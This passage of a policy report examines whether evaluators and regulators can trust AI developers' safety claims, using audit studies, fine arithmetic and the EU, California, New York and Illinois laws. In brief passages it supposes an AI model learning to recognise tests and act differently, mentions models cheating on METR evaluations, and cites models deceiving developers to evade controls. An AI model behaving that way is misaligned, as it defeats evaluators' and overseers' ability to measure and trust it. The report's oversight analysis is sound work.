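Under the old system, the audits were almost useless for identifying factories over the limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Out of every 100 factories, at least 52 of the 93 that passed were over the limit, so a pass lowered the chance that a factory was over it from 59% to 56% at best.

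Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit. The factories they audited reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. The factories presumably expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. If the regulator had lacked the power to punish them, more honest audits might not have reduced pollution.

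Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that their honesty depended more on the terms of the job than on their character. The regulator could not have solved its problem just by choosing auditors who shared its concern for clean air.

The researchers changed the assignment, the fee and the checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Stopping factories from paying their auditors directly might have achieved little if nobody had repeated the measurements.

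### How far the comparison with AI holds

The weaknesses carry over to AI more easily than the repairs do. Each weakness can arise only when a company or its checker gains from a false belief and the overseer sees only part of the facts. Both conditions can hold for AI developers and evaluators. The repairs depended on features of these industries that AI only partly shares.

Older fields have more agreement than AI about what to measure. Once the engineers had measured 1.5 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre against a limit of 0.043, nobody had to debate whether the Jetta was clean. By contrast, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. Older fields have doubtful cases too. The FDA found 12 of the 74 antidepressant trials neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, but the drug companies had named their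 main measure in advance. An AI developer could also name its main measure before testing a model, even if experts disagreed about whether it was the best one.

Overseers in the other industries also had a better idea of what to look for. The auditors in Gujarat knew to measure dust, and the engineers in California knew which gas mattered. An evaluator that reads a sample of a model's conversations must first decide what counts as a warning sign, and may miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described before. Overseers can miss well-understood hazards too, as happened with the 737 MAX. Engineers had long known that sensors fail, but the FAA did not know how much damage MCAS could do if one did.

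AI products also change faster than cars. When Volkswagen made its admission sixteen months after the university's report, the report's findings still applied because the same cars were on the road. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in that period, so an investigation that took as long could accurately describe a model that nobody uses any more.

The defeat device is probably the closest parallel, but the AI version could be harder to uncover. Somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software, so there were people who could confess and code that investigators could find. An AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and the developer could then honestly deny wrongdoing. Anyone could rent a Passat and test it on the road. The nearest equivalent for a public model is to query it through ordinary customer accounts, with questions that resemble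 normal use. That would reveal whether the developer had given evaluators a special version, as long as it could not identify their accounts. This test is not possible for a model that the developer uses only internally.

Randomly assigning auditors would be difficult because there are only a few leading AI developers, compared with hundreds of factories in Gujarat, and few evaluators have the skills to assess them. But repeating a random sample of an evaluator's measurements requires only one other competent evaluator with the same access. This check would suit arrangements in which a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, as Anthropic does with Accenture.

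In some respects AI is easier to check than cars or chimneys. Thompson and colleagues could not generalise from three cars to a whole model line because individual cars differ. Two copies of an AI model with the same weights and settings are the same product, so a test of one applies to the other. An evaluator can also ask a model thousands of questions in a day, and a developer can record everything the model does, whereas a carmaker cannot record every journey.

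The FDA's register seems the most promising remedy to copy, because developers would have to reveal few secrets. They would list each important safety test before running it and say which result they would treat as the main one. Registration works for drugs partly because the FDA can refuse to approve them, and whether AI law provides comparable pressure is a separate question. It also helps that a drug trial is hard to hide, since it takes months and involves hospitals, doctors and patients, any of whom might ask what happened to the results. An AI developer, however, can run a safety test in an afternoon on its own computers, look at the score, and only then decide whether to register the test and run it again.

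## Can penalties and legal duties make up for divergent interests?

The FDA can keep a drug off the market, whereas AI laws rely mainly on fines. A fine can give an evaluator grounds for deterrence-based trust, which rests on the developer expecting to lose more by lying than it would gain. The evaluator then doesn't need to judge the developer's values, but it needs to know roughly how much the developer would gain by lying, how large the penalty would be and how likely the authorities are to impose it.

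### When a fine makes honesty pay

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could earn an extra $100 million by hiding a failed safety test, and the law allows a fine of 3% of turnover, or $600 million. Hiding the test loses money on average only if the chance of being caught and fined is above about 17%. If the authorities could also take away the $100 million, a chance above about 14% would be enough.

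A developer pays a fine only if somebody discovers the hidden test, an authority brings a case, and the authority proves whatever the law requires, such as negligence. If outsiders would discover the test 40% of the time and the authority would win a third of its cases, the chance of a fine is only 13%, so the developer still gains by hiding the test. The fine may also be lower than the maximum. A $200 million fine would deter the developer only if the chance of paying it were above 50%.

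A larger fine can compensate for poor detection, but only up to a point. If the chance of punishment were 1%, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, half the developer's turnover, to deter the developer. No fine would deter a developer that was certain nobody could find out. Penalties therefore depend on information from sources the developer does not control. Under the same law, an evaluator has good reason to believe the developer's stated version number, because a fingerprint could prove it false, and much less reason to believe a denial that any incident occurred inside the company.

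Regulators also need a reason to enforce the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models users choosing whether to adopt an AI product, developers choosing whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators choosing whether to enforce them. Members of each group tend to copy those who do better. An unsafe developer pays a penalty *u* only if a user adopts its product and the regulator enforces the rules. If a share *x* of users adopt and a share *z* of regulators enforce, complying is more profitable when *u* × *x* × *z* exceeds the cost of compliance. With a penalty of $600 million, a compliance cost of $100 million and every user adopting, more than a sixth of regulators must enforce the rules to make complying more profitable.

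In the basic model, however, enforcement costs regulators money and earns them nothing, so they always do better by neglecting it. Heavier penalties for developers do not change this. Alalawi and colleagues found that rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers led to some safe development, provided the product was not too risky for users. But regulators earn fewer rewards as more developers comply, so they have less reason to keep checking. In another version, users refuse products overseen by regulators with a bad reputation, and regulators receive funding only when users adopt. Regulators then have a reason to enforce the rules even when every developer complies, as long as enforcement is not too expensive and there is public information about how well each regulator has done its job. The model is very simple, but it suggests that an evaluator should look at an authority's record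 as well as the maximum fine.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask questions and check the answers. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the act requires from developers of general-purpose AI models, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must specify the information, set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that lets its lawyers answer remains fully responsible for what they supply.

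Because incomplete answers are banned, the Commission can fine a developer for selective disclosure even if every figure it supplied is true. But whether an answer is complete depends on the question. If the Commission asked for "relevant test results", a developer could argue that a discarded run was not relevant. If it asked for every run of a named test between March and June, including failed and interrupted runs, the developer could not make that argument. The Commission therefore needs to know something about a developer's records before it can write a good request.

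The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself when the information the office has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code, through technical means. These experts would not have to rely on the developer's goodwill for access.

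Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they intentionally or negligently break the rules, mislead the Commission or refuse access to a model. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

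The Commission's power to request information from developers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. By early December, no fine under Article 101 appeared to have been made public, which is unsurprising after only four months. Any requests for information would be harder to detect, because Article 91 does not require the Commission to announce them.

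### What three American states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

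They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. These summaries are confidential, so private evaluators don't see them.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The theft of a model's weights does not count until it has hurt someone. A developer could therefore report every critical safety incident and still leave out much that an evaluator would want to know.

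SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. Because the ban is not limited to public statements or reports to the state, its wording could cover a developer's answers to a private evaluator, such as those Anthropic gave to METR's checklist. Even true results could count as misleading if the developer reported them selectively. But only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so someone would have to tell the attorney general about the answers.

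New York's law resembles California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which can consider requiring further reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar ban on false or misleading statements. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The table shows the position in December 2026.

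| Law | Main information that developers must supply | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, answers and model access, on request, to the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Power to request information in force since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework and model reports; incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to the state | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
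| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus an annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits begin in 2028 |

The states' fines are small for companies of this size. The next table shows how likely punishment would have to be for each maximum fine to outweigh the gain from a single deception, ignoring any other losses to the developer.

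| Maximum fine | Gain of $500,000 | Gain of $10 million | Gain of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | Never enough | Never enough |
| $3 million | 17% | Never enough | Never enough |
| $600 million | 0.08% | 1.7% | 17% |

Legislators had considered higher fines. An analysis for the California Legislature lists a cut in SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also cut its maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, which had been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for any later one. Even the original fines would not have outweighed a gain of $100 million unless the state could prove several violations.

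A lawsuit can harm a developer much more than the fine alone, because customers and investors may learn what its internal records contain. California's case against OpenAI shows that the state will sue a leading developer, but it is too recent to show whether the threat of a lawsuit makes developers more truthful.

### The audits that begin in 2028

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require this.

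The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a Senate version of the bill, sets out how the audits would work, though the final act may differ in some details. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the act. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

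The auditor would have information that no reader of a public safety report has. For example, if a developer's published framework promised a test before each release, the auditor could ask for the results for every model released that year. But the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act, which includes following its own framework, and does not certify that any model is safe. A developer that promises little in its framework will find the audit easier to pass.

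The developer also chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it, which is close to the system under which Gujarat's auditors underreported violations. Even if the fee does not depend on this year's result, the auditor may still worry about next year's contract. The bill's text on audits does not provide for assigning auditors at random or repeating a sample of their checks.

Trade secrets limit how much others can learn from the audit. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict their note-taking. It must publish the report within 30 days, but it may redact both the published version and the copy it sends to the state. The report must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, so unless the developer redacts that part, readers can at least see whether the auditor examined original test logs or only summaries.

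### A promise at the White House

The developers made voluntary promises before the Illinois audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company could break its promise and dismiss its auditor without breaking a law.

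The accord therefore adds little deterrence of its own, apart from the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. It could still provide information, since an auditor with good access may discover a hidden test even if no one can impose a fine. It might also make existing penalties more effective. If a developer announced that its auditor had found no serious weakness in its handling of catastrophic risk when the auditor had found one, the announcement could violate California's ban on misleading statements. The accord itself would remain unenforceable, but the auditor's working papers could help the state prove its case.

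Whether penalties and legal duties can make up for divergent interests depends on the auditor's freedom to speak. If the auditor can share its findings only with the company, outsiders have no more reason to believe the company's account of them than anything else the company says.

### Employees as an independent source

Employees can reveal facts that an auditor would not think to ask about. Bommasani and colleagues argue that legal protection for whistleblowers can make more information available than developers choose to disclose. Such protection can also make penalties more effective. The developer in the earlier example would gain $100 million by hiding a test and risk a fine of $600 million. If inspectors alone had a 10% chance of discovering the test, the developer would hide it. If four employees also know about the test and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the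 chance of discovery rises to 27%, well above the 17% at which hiding the test stops being profitable.

With only one such employee, the chance is 14.5%, which is not enough. A developer could therefore reduce its risk by telling fewer people. The calculation also assumes that employees decide independently, but colleagues often fear the same manager. None of the four Boeing representatives who reportedly knew about the simulator result told the FAA.

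SB 53 is meant to reduce that fear. It bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report certain concerns to the proper recipient. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Employees can recover their legal fees and ask a court for a temporary order, and the court must consider whether retaliation would discourage others from speaking. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

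The protection has important gaps. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments removed contractors from the protection. The people to whom employees can report under the protection include the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not private evaluators. An employee who told METR about a missing log might have less protection than one who told the attorney general the same thing. This gap could matter in cases like the disputed OpenAI dismissals, which two of the employees blame on their contact with evaluators.

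Private evaluators may never see reports that employees make to the state. SB 53 lets officials share these reports with legislators and other authorities, and requires the attorney general to publish an anonymised annual summary starting in 2027. The reports can still help an evaluator indirectly by making the developer more careful about what it says.

New York's final RAISE Act includes neither whistleblower protections nor third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue, whereas California lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

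### Does control destroy goodwill?

Penalties and audits might also make developers less willing to help. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied this effect in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their experiment, one player, the agent, decided how many of 120 points to give to another, the principal, who received double that number. Beforehand, the principal could require a minimum or leave the agent free to choose. An agent who cared only about their own points would give exactly the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so a principal facing such an agent would always do better by requiring a minimum.

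Most agents did not behave like this. When the principal could impose a minimum of 10 points, agents gave an average of 23 if left free and 17.5 if the minimum was imposed. A minimum of 5 reduced giving by even more, while a minimum of 20 made little difference. Many of the agents who gave less under control said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

An evaluator could likewise lose a developer's voluntary help. Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure after METR asked for details, but a developer that feels under suspicion might answer only the literal question and look no further. The results also suggest that weak control may be the worst kind. A small fine with little chance of detection could make a developer less willing to help without forcing it to reveal much.

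But a routine audit is probably less offensive than the principal's decision in the experiment. The principal chose to restrict a particular agent, who could reasonably take it personally. When the experimenters set the minimum of 10, agents gave more than when a principal chose it. Illinois will require an audit of every large developer, whatever its record, and companies already submit to yearly audits of their accounts without treating them as accusations. A surprise inspection prompted by a rumour might well cause more resentment.

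The experiment also measured generosity rather than honesty. Agents had nothing to conceal and could give less without deceiving anybody, so the results are better evidence that control can discourage voluntary help than that it makes people lie. An evaluator could reasonably accept less help in exchange for truthful answers about the few facts that would decide its verdict.

### Cost, secrecy and candid records

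A developer could also object that audits are expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Delay could cost far more. In the earlier example, releasing a model three months sooner earned an extra $500 million, so each week of delay would cost about $38 million. The Illinois audit should not cause such delays, because it is annual and is not a condition of releasing a model, but a rule that required an audit before every release might.

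All three state laws largely accommodate the objection about secrecy by letting developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Investigators who gained access to the original could later compare the two versions. Until then, other readers have to rely on the developer's explanation.

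A more serious problem is that liability can discourage companies from keeping candid records. Suppose an engineer writes in an internal memo that the company's monitoring would probably miss a certain kind of attack. The memo helps colleagues fix the weakness, but it could also help a plaintiff show that the company knew about it. A cautious company may tell its engineers to discuss such doubts by phone, so an auditor who arrives six months later will find no written record of them.

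California's law partly protects developers that report incidents. It exempts their reports to the state from public records requests, and its fines are for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. But the act doesn't prevent a plaintiff in another case from asking a court for the underlying records. The duty to report also begins only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. In New York, the deadline can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to delay reporting by avoiding a formal conclusion, but it doesn't help if the developer never looked for incidents.

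Penalties for missing records could give developers a reason to look for problems. SB 53 already provides some basis for this, because it lets the attorney general seek a fine when a large developer violates its own framework. If a developer committed in its framework to logging every internal test, it could be fined for a missing log even if nobody knew what the log would have contained.
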